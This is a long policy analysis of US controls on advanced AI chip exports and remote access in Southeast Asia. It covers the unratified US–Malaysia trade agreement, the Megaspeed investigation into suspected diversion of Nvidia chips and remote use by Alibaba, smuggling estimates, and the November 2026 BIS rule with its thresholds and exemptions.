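Malaysia has promised Washington more than this, but in an agreement that has never taken effect. The White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), signed that October, commits Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also make sure its companies don't undermine those controls, and cooperate in restricting business with companies on the Entity List. In return, Washington may consider this cooperation when deciding on exports to Malaysia.

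The Malaysian government reads the clause much more loosely. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says the article "merely states" that the two countries will cooperate, subject to Malaysian law. The text refers to Malaysia's "domestic regulatory process", so Malaysia can choose how to align its rules, but the wording offers less support for not aligning them at all.

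Another article of the agreement bars Malaysia from using import licensing in a way that restricts American goods, so a strict license for Nvidia chips might break the same agreement that was supposed to bring Malaysia into line on exports. That depends on whether chips made in Taiwan count as American goods.

The agreement is not yet binding. It was still unratified in November 2026, and it takes effect only after both sides confirm that they have completed their legal procedures. In March, Malaysia's trade minister called it "no longer applicable" because the US Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs behind it, but neither government gave formal notice to end it, according to RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026). By November, Johari was citing the agreement again to hold Washington to its promise of a 19% tariff, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff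 ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027* reports.

Malaysia has cooperated with the United States more than its legal position would suggest. After BIS put the cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities on the Entity List in November 2026, the Malaysian government had its investment agency tell data centers not to host or serve them. Johari, a government minister, told operators that anyone unwilling to comply with US rules "should not operate in Malaysia". Such a warning is easier to drop than a treaty obligation, but it can quickly influence companies that need government approval for land and power.

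### Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand

Singapore now matters more as a base for owners than as a place to put chips. Its 300 megawatts of promised new capacity is less than the Nusajaya campus alone has, and DayOne broke ground on its first data center in Singapore only in July 2025. But DayOne, Princeton Digital, Megaspeed and one of Aolani's investors have their headquarters there. The best-documented Chinese rental in the region therefore has Singaporean funding and uses chips in Malaysia. A Singaporean rule on company conduct could have a wider effect than the size of the country's data centers suggests.

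Indonesia has a smaller version of the same mixture. In 2025, Oracle planned to become the only tenant at DayOne's sites on Batam, an island near Singapore. The sites could support at least 120 megawatts. ByteDance was considering a cluster of more than 7,000 Nvidia B200 chips elsewhere in the country, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s. That is a fifth the size of its Malaysian plan, and there are no reports that the Indonesian cluster went ahead.

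Thailand drew less of the early construction than Malaysia, which in 2025 had more than two-thirds of the capacity being built in Southeast Asia's five main growth markets, according to the consultancy DC Byte. Thailand ranks high as a chip importer, but that ranking doesn't show how many chips stayed or who used them. The clearest public sign of a link to China is that Megaspeed's blacklisted affiliates have a presence in Thailand. That link involves suspected smuggling, so it is weak evidence about ordinary rentals.

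### Malaysia's interest in serving both sides

Malaysia describes its foreign policy as neutral, and neutrality has helped it attract data center investment. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, or roughly $14.5 billion. China and Singapore followed with around 38 billion ringgit each. Data centers and cloud services made up 35% of all approved investment. Malaysia's government has little reason to choose between the United States and China until one of them forces it to.

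In November 2026, BIS began to require licenses for chips going to Malaysia and its neighbors and restricted renting computing power to Chinese companies. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, expects Malaysia to lose the most in Southeast Asia. In its worst case, the country's economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is small compared with the growth of about 5% that Malaysia expects in 2026. One likely reason is that much of the spending on a data center goes to imported servers, which add little to Malaysian output.

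CIMB's worst case may be too mild. It assumes six months of disruption at existing sites and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The former project manager, now based in Shanghai, told The Straits Times that up to half of all signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Bankers said that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian projects had stopped and could stay frozen for up to six months. One investment banker said, "if the GPUs can't come in, you can't even offer any compute." DayOne paused its plans to sell shares.

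Analysts at Kenanga and another Malaysian bank, RHB, are less worried because the builders they follow work mostly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Qualifying American companies don't need the new licenses. The power shortage may also help. If a lack of grid connections is limiting Johor's growth, any connection that a Chinese tenant gives up is valuable to the next customer, and data center companies say that demand still exceeds supply. Malaysia would then lose less money than the Chinese share of its capacity suggests, and more of its data centers would have American tenants.

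David Black, whose firm BlackBox Research has worked in the AI sector, warned that a total ban on chip exports would push countries like Malaysia toward Beijing. Huawei makes few chips, so these countries would probably struggle to replace American chips with Chinese ones, but a ban could still bring them closer to China diplomatically. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, sees the stricter rules as an opportunity. He wants Malaysia to strengthen its own oversight, market itself as a secure place for AI and build up domestic demand, so that its data centers depend less on Chinese customers.

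## Megaspeed and the diversion of chips to China

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within three years of its founding. US officials suspect that some of its chips ended up in China. Journalists have also reported that the Chinese internet company Alibaba remotely used Megaspeed chips that stayed in Malaysia. The two allegations rest on different evidence and raise different legal questions, though news coverage often mixes them. The evidence for remote use is much stronger, but remote use may have been legal before November 2026. That month, the US Justice and Commerce departments confirmed that they were investigating Megaspeed, but they announced no charges.

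### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed began as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and split off in 2023. 7Road's shareholders include China's central government and several local governments, according to 自由財經's *供應610億輝達晶片給中企白手套現蹤？*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times investigation from October 2025.

That investigation put Megaspeed's Nvidia purchases at nearly $2 billion. Later figures are higher. Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion in imports from 2023 to November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, and The Tech Portal reports more than $4.8 billion over two years.

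Reuters later obtained 110 internal contract records from 2024 and 2025 that add up to $13.3 billion. The total includes deposits, loans, data center leases and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure chip purchases. The records also list individual orders, according to The Standard's *Megaspeed's $13 billion in AI computing deals*. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, placed the largest with Aivres, a California server maker with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur.

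| Orders from Aivres | Price | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | about 17,900 | about 41,000 |
| 3,450 servers with H100 chips | $843 million | 27,600 | 27,600 |
| 3,066 servers with H200 chips | $746 million | about 24,500 | about 24,500 |

The chip counts assume 72 chips per module and eight per server, which fits the prices. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same computing speed. The orders total about 93,000 H100-equivalents, more than Washington allowed G42 to buy in late 2025. Reuters could not establish which orders Aivres filled or whether anyone obtained the export licenses that some orders may have needed.

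Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a cryptocurrency site's version of a Bloomberg report. The company had a reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect that day. The GB300 order is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. Megaspeed could still order from a server maker even if Nvidia refused to sell to it directly. Nvidia has since said it doesn't plan to sell to Aivres.

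### The evidence that Alibaba used the chips remotely

The New York Times, citing five people familiar with the arrangement, reported in November 2026 that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. The Malaysian site Lowyat.NET summarizes the story in *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*. Infrawatch, an intelligence firm, also found that computer systems connected to YTL's network at the site carried Alibaba's name, including software for monitoring equipment remotely.

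Two of the sources said that Alibaba would first commit to becoming a customer, and that Megaspeed would use that commitment to raise money for chips and then pay a company such as YTL to house them. Data traveled by cable from Malaysia to Singapore and on to China.

Corporate records support the financial part of this account. The Straits Times reported in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* that Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and other assets in June 2024 to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. The pledge gave Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations, and it was still active in November 2026.

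The Reuters records list two deposits from Apex in March 2025: $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out to almost $3.5 million per system. A few months later, Megaspeed paid Aivres about $3.2 million for each GB300 module, or $3.8 million with additional components. If the systems were similar, Apex's deposits covered most or all of the price of the hardware. In that case Alibaba, unlike an ordinary tenant, would have put up the money for the chips it planned to use.

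Another agreement with Apex added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, for delivery by February 2026. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The added capacity equals about 45,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or about half that if it refers to 8-bit ones.

Still, Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* notes that the records don't identify who used the computing power or show that anyone in China connected to it. The evidence that Alibaba used the chips comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources and from Infrawatch. Culper Research, a short seller that stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, claimed in May 2026, before Reuters published the records, that Alibaba had financed billions of dollars of Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. The deposits make that claim more plausible.

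YTL called reports that its data centers had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", according to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*. The company said it provides space, power, cooling and connectivity under arrangements that comply with Malaysian law and US trade controls. Its denial addresses the alleged chip transfers, but the New York Times did not report such transfers at the Johor site. YTL could have rented space to Speedmatrix without itself supplying any computing power to Alibaba.

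Alibaba said it had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Neither statement rules out remote use of the chips, because both companies could regard it as legal.

Whether the arrangement was legal depends partly on why Megaspeed bought the chips, because the 2023 export rule covered shipments on behalf of Chinese companies but apparently not rentals. If Megaspeed bought the chips for its own cloud business and later rented them to a Chinese company, it had a good case that the rule allowed this. If it bought them on Alibaba's behalf and with Alibaba's money, prosecutors could argue that the original shipment needed a license even though the chips never went to China.

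US investigators are also examining whether Megaspeed is really a Chinese company. If its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Megaspeed would have needed licenses for its advanced chips no matter who rented them. Nvidia said in 2025 that its compliance team had looked into this and found that a company outside China owned and ran Megaspeed, with no Chinese shareholders.

### The evidence that chips went to China

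Suspicion of smuggling dates to at least September 2024, when a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia. Some of the Nvidia hardware was still in its original boxes, which made US officials worry that someone might ship it elsewhere after the visit. They also suspected, without conclusive proof, that other chips had already gone to China, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of the 2025 New York Times investigation.

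The most important evidence is that Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centers, according to a Bloomberg finding relayed in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Bloomberg also found Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data center capacity could account for.

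The explanation may be innocent. Megaspeed bought most of its chips in a rush, and some of its buildings weren't ready, so thousands of servers could have been waiting in warehouses when Nvidia's inspectors came. It signed for 96 megawatts at YTL only in May 2025, and a proposed 100-megawatt site elsewhere in Malaysia was due in 2026. But this explanation becomes weaker with time, because few companies leave billions of dollars' worth of chips in boxes for more than a year. A new count of serial numbers could test it. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it would do more spot checks. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that Nvidia declined to comment when Bloomberg asked in April 2026 whether it had recently visited one of Megaspeed's sites.

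In November 2026, Bloomberg found that two Chinese companies had installed restricted Nvidia Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. One of the companies had offered hardware at the site to a bank as collateral for a loan, and the serial number in its documents matched a GB300 rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. In 2024, Megaspeed had presented the same project to investors as its largest data center without naming the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*.

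The find is good evidence that Blackwell hardware reached China, where nobody could lawfully ship it without a US license, but weak evidence that Megaspeed sent it. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, built the rack, while Megaspeed's largest known orders went to Aivres. Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack. One rack and one server are also far too little to account for tens of thousands of missing chips.

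Tom's Hardware mentions a 2025 claim that Megaspeed helped move around $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. That figure is close to the value of Megaspeed's purchases reported by the New York Times, which wrote that officials were examining whether some of those chips had gone to China. The $2 billion is therefore probably the value of everything Megaspeed bought, rather than of any chips it smuggled.

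### The investigations in three countries

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity. It requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang in June 2025, and that the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says Huang left the company in August 2025.

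Singapore's police said in 2025 that they were investigating whether Megaspeed had broken local laws. They also questioned its founder and restricted her travel. In November 2026, Singaporean authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts. The two countries did cooperate on the joint inspection, but that doesn't establish how much evidence Washington shared afterward.

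Singapore has a separate fraud case over servers that may contain Nvidia chips, but it is not evidence against Megaspeed. The minister K. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that the investigation was independent and not directly tied to US export controls, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

On November 10, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". But three days later, his ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips, and that its visits to data centers had not cleared any company, The Straits Times reported. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there had been no indication of Megaspeed moving chips out of the country.

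Malaysia's permit records alone can't show whether Megaspeed's chips were diverted to China. Malaysia began requiring permits to export such chips in July 2025, two months after Megaspeed had completed most of its purchases. Chips that left before then would have needed no Malaysian permit, even if sending them to China broke American law.

### What the blacklisting changes

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that they could divert advanced computing products to unauthorized users, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS did not publicly claim to have proved any diversion.

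The additions include Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's parent company Swiftdata, and its subsidiaries in Thailand and Indonesia. The seventh is MSFusion, a Malaysian company that Megaspeed owned in 2024 and that now belongs to a Cayman Islands company, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia chips. BIS had left out Footnote 4, a provision that extends a listing to more goods made abroad with American technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS replied that sending any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed without a license is illegal wherever the chip is made. BIS is probably right about advanced chips, because the foreign direct product rule for AI chips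 applies worldwide. The omission could still matter for less powerful chips, as Tom's Hardware explains in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

The listing makes BIS very unlikely to grant Megaspeed a license and makes American spare parts harder to get. But Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier, and a separate rule that took effect four days before the listing already required licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia and its neighbors. Malaysia has advised data centers not to host the blacklisted companies, which could have a faster effect than the American listing because the servers Megaspeed already has need a building and power.

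Some landlords had already found other tenants to replace Megaspeed, which was under investigation. Bridge Data Centres, which the American private equity firm Bain Capital owns, told its lenders in February 2026 that it had given all 68.4 megawatts set aside for Megaspeed to Zenlayer, a Los Angeles company.

Members of both parties in Congress have asked why the listing took so long. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wrote that the Commerce Department had delayed despite repeated national security warnings, and Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's inquiry. The delay may have been part of a general pause in listings. BIS had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

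### How many chips smugglers have moved

Megaspeed could account for only a small part of the smuggling that researchers believe has occurred. If, hypothetically, 50,000 of its H100s had gone to China, they would make up less than 8% of Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggling through 2025.

| What the estimate covers | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted chips in China by mid-2025, according to US officials | about 25,000 chips | May include only cases that officials knew about |
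| Servers sent from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025, from the gap in customs records | roughly 105,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents | Covers one route and may include ordinary servers |
| All smuggling through 2025, according to Epoch AI | 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million | The top of the range is more than five times the bottom |

The officials' figure comes from a Bloomberg investigation, summarized in RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). Megaspeed paid about $31,000 per H100-equivalent for H100 servers and $20,000 for GB300 modules, and the second row uses those prices to convert the $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found into chips. Smugglers probably charge more than Megaspeed paid, but customs values may not include their profit.

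The officials' estimate now looks too low. By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. At the prices Megaspeed paid, $2 billion would buy 45,000 to 65,000 chips. These are allegations, and some of the shipments may not have reached China, but prosecutors can't have found every smuggler.

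The number of chips repaired in China provides another check on the smuggling estimates. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) reports that about a dozen companies in China fix advanced Nvidia chips that the United States bans from sale there, and that one of them handles up to 500 a month. People in the industry say that a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, so 500 repairs a month would correspond to between 12,000 and 30,000 chips in use. A dozen shops of that size would mean 144,000 to 360,000, though the other shops may be much smaller. Not all of these chips were smuggled, because Nvidia sold the older A100 legally in China until September 2022. The calculation can't confirm Epoch AI's number, but it makes a total of 25,000 hard to believe.

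In mid-2025, people familiar with US investigations and with China's black market told Bloomberg that they doubted any network could smuggle more than 100,000 high-end processors. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't require a single network of that size, since many small groups could move the same number. By October, the New York Times was citing experts who thought smugglers had moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips (article reproduced in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*).

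### Smuggling compared with renting

Chinese companies may get about as much computing power from renting abroad as from smuggled chips. Estimates from ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress together imply about 670,000 rented H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 smuggled ones. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because the rental share is a projection for the end of 2026 and the smuggling estimate stops a year earlier. Given Epoch AI's range, smuggled compute could be less than half or more than twice rented compute.

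Individual rentals are much better documented than individual smuggling cases. Datasection, a Japanese company, has reserved most of its first 15,000 Blackwell chips for China's Tencent for three years, according to a Financial Times report covered in ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. Those chips come to about 35,000 H100-equivalents. Adding the 82,000 that Aolani planned for ByteDance and the 93,000 in Megaspeed's listed orders gives roughly 210,000, or almost a third of the estimated rental total. But some of these chips may not be running, and Chinese companies may not use all of them. Smuggling cases are harder to find because everyone involved has a reason to hide them, so the shorter public record doesn't mean there is less smuggling.

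Rented chips are more useful than smuggled ones for some work because a cloud company can install thousands together, with a fast network and Nvidia's support. Smuggled chips may arrive in small batches, and Nvidia doesn't service them. Nvidia has said that using restricted products without its support is a "nonstarter", but the repair trade shows that Chinese companies keep such chips running.

Rented chips are also easier for Washington to cut off. Datasection can end its agreements with Tencent if US rules change, and its management says it could find new customers quickly.

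## The US rule of November 2026 on renting AI chips to Chinese companies

Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship advanced AI chips to any data center outside the United States if they know it will rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100s provide. This is the main provision of BIS's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS will consider applications case by case, so neither requirement is a ban.

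BIS did not draft the rule itself. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department ordered the rule and wrote it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen such a thing. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale sees the wording as a sign of a split within the government.

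The split was already public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. BIS, part of Lutnick's department, now has to decide on licenses under a rule that other officials wrote, so its decisions could be much looser or stricter than the text suggests.

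### How the control on renting works

The control applies when an exporter has "knowledge" that a data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from Macau or the countries in Group D:5, which include China. Under US export rules, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable.

A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts, and so would a new subsidiary incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The National Law Review quotes BIS as wanting to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

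It is less clear how BIS would treat a startup headquartered in Singapore with mostly Chinese shareholders. Most law firms describe a test based on headquarters, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes one that also covers companies that people or firms in China own or control.

The control also applies when a Chinese company uses a middleman. BIS counts computing power rented to a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If a Singaporean software firm rented 1,000 H100s in Johor to run a language model for a Chinese bank, the chips would probably count as serving the bank.

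The control also applies after delivery. If a data center in Thailand buys 5,000 chips for local customers and rents them to Alibaba a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer within Thailand. The operator then needs a license, even if it didn't import the chips. Anyone who ships chips without a license must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing.

The rule doesn't exempt American cloud companies operating abroad, as WilmerHale points out. But it doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because their chips were never exported. Oracle would need a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company, but the rule wouldn't stop it from renting the same number in Texas.

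### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is just under 758. The National Law Review made the same calculation for newer hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
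| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The B300 has a higher TPP than the B200 because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, a common format for training, the two chips run at about the same speed.

To see what the threshold allows, suppose a Chinese company trains a model on 758 H100s for 90 days. In practice, training uses only part of a chip's peak speed, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

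758 chips × 989.5 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The Chinese company would therefore do roughly a tenth of GPT-4's training in 90 days and would need more than two years for all of it. The result would be almost the same with 334 B200s, because each does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut the time by up to half on either chip.

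A company limited to one site of this size couldn't train a frontier model from scratch in a useful amount of time. But it could adapt an existing model, test research ideas on small models, or run a finished model for many users.

The threshold is low compared with the deals Chinese companies have made. The 36,000 Blackwell chips that Aolani planned to run for ByteDance in Malaysia would have a TPP of about 1.3 billion, or 108 times the threshold. The 15,000 that Datasection set aside mostly for Tencent would have a TPP about 45 times the threshold if they were all B200s.

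The new limit is also low compared with earlier US policy. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company in a middle-tier country import 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice as much. However, that limit covered purchases by any customer, while the new one covers only access for companies from restricted countries. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. At the world average of at most 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, 758 H100s need about half a megawatt.

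### Small rentals and linked sites

A Chinese company could still rent from several data centers and stay below the limit at each. Ten unrelated sites with 700 H100s each would provide 7,000 chips, more than nine times the limit.

BIS tried to prevent this by counting "linked data centers" as one. These are networked sites that share work and copy data as a single system. The link can be digital, so the sites can be in different countries. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

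The provision should work fairly well against large training runs, because a company that spread one run across ten sites would have to link them. It works less well against uses that divide easily. A company can answer users' questions from ten separate sites, or run a different experiment at each, without connecting them. If AI research depends mainly on many small experiments, the control will slow Chinese developers less than the training calculation suggests.

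Law firms' summaries also differ on whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that covered "companies" receive at a site, which suggests a combined total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to capacity for "a" restricted company and advises operators to keep a running total for each customer group. A site that rented 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese startups would need a license only under the combined count.

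### Checking the customer's customers

A chip seller usually knows which data center is buying, but not who will rent the chips. BIS now expects sellers to find out. They must obtain, and be able to give BIS, details of the data center's customer checks, including whether any customer is directly or indirectly Chinese-owned or Chinese-controlled.

If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator that promises its tenants secrecy will therefore have trouble buying chips. Malaysia doesn't require data centers to name their end users, so the US rule may produce better records of who uses chips in Malaysia than Malaysian law does.

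But a seller can check only the information that the data center's operator provides. A Chinese company could rent through a firm whose owners appear independent of it, and the published descriptions of the rule mention no requirement that the hardware report how it is used. BIS would then have to discover the arrangement through an informant, financial records or an inspection.

BIS also gave itself a faster way to handle suspicious cases. It can notify a company that certain items need a license for a particular person or destination, even if the general rule wouldn't require one.

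### The exemption for recommendation systems

The control doesn't apply to computing power that a Chinese company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks videos on TikTok or products in an online store. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

The system may only rank, filter or suggest content and products. It can't generate text, images, video or software, or include a model that does. That last condition could exclude some newer systems if they use a language model to interpret what a user wants.

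The supplier must also report the Chinese company's name, the TPP provided and the checks the supplier made, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). These reports would show BIS how much AI computing power companies such as ByteDance claim to use for recommendations abroad. But the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and a report filed before the chips are in use can't rule that out.

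The text of the rule also conflicts with its introduction. According to Katten, the introduction gives operators of data centers that serve these systems only 90 days before they need a license, while the regulation itself simply exempts them. Katten recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Existing rentals and the February deadline

Data centers that were already renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Chinese AI companies had expected the rule. Reuters reported on November 12 that they were trying to secure capacity abroad, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Signing early gives them at most 90 extra days unless the data centers get licenses.

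BIS wrote that an operator that misses the deadline would "face future export restrictions". But as WilmerHale notes, BIS didn't identify which prohibition the license would lift, so it is unclear whether continuing the rental would by itself be illegal.

Losing access to American chips would be a heavy penalty for a cloud company that plans to keep buying them. A company that has already filled its site might prefer to keep renting to its Chinese tenant until the chips are obsolete. BIS would then have to stop the service through the Entity List, restrictions on spare parts, or pressure on the host government.

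BIS could also approve the rentals. According to Katten, it reviews applications for computing services case by case, while direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies still face a presumption of denial. So on paper, a Chinese company has a better chance of legally renting a B300 than buying one. BIS hasn't published criteria for approving rentals or said how it would treat a Chinese bank compared with an AI developer.

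### Licenses for five countries

Under the rule's other main requirement, exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers all five to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies even to cloud companies with no Chinese customers.

BIS will consider how well the country's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates with American investigators when it reviews an application. Malaysia's new checks on its data centers could therefore help local companies get chips. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse export status, and that the firms involved could be blacklisted.

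Exporters can ship chips without a license to a company that is headquartered in the United States or has an American parent. They must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the TPP, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026).

This exemption depends on who receives the chips, not who owns the building. If Oracle installs its own servers in a hall it rents from DayOne in Johor, the shipment should qualify because Oracle is headquartered in the United States, even though DayOne is Singaporean. A Malaysian cloud company installing the same servers in the next hall would need a license.

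The requirement therefore gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. They avoid the paperwork, and a customer that wants thousands of chips by a certain date can't be sure that BIS will decide on a local company's application in time. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026), a report for The Straits Times, described the rule as a crackdown that could end the region's data center boom. That seems too strong for sites with American tenants, but it may be right for small local firms that planned to serve Chinese customers.

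The secretary of commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. An earlier press report also named Norway and South Africa, but neither is in the published rule. If Chinese demand moved to another country without a license requirement, the control on renting would already apply there, and BIS could later add that country to the list.

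### The UAE, Saudi Arabia and India

The control on renting applies in all three countries, but they differ in whether chips need a license to enter.

| Destination | License for advanced AI chips | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Required | Shipments that involve only approved parties |
| Saudi Arabia | Required | None for American companies under the new rule |
| India | Not required for ordinary use | None needed |
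| Malaysia and the four others | Required | American-headquartered recipients, with monthly reports |

For the UAE, BIS kept the system it set up in July, including the list of approved parties. It had to put the license requirement on a new legal basis because the old basis for the most powerful chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule. G42 can still import chips without a license until April 2027, but it now needs BIS's permission to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company. The July rule didn't address such rentals.

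Saudi Arabia isn't one of the five newly listed countries because chip exports to it already needed licenses. Morrison Foerster writes that the November rule restores the earlier requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which have applied to Saudi Arabia since 2023. The exemption that American companies have in Malaysia doesn't apply in Saudi Arabia, so Amazon can send Nvidia chips to its own data centers in Johor and report them afterward, but it needs a license to send the same chips to Riyadh.

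India gained because BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's cap on Indian imports, which it had never enforced. India has been in Country Group A:5 since 2018 and isn't on the new list.

BIS has formally removed the Diffusion Rule's country tiers, its worldwide license requirement and its exception for small orders. It also dropped a control on exporting the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain AI models. The foreign direct product rule still covers AI chips worldwide, including those sent to India. The new rule restricts certain customers and destinations rather than setting national quantity limits, as the Diffusion Rule did.

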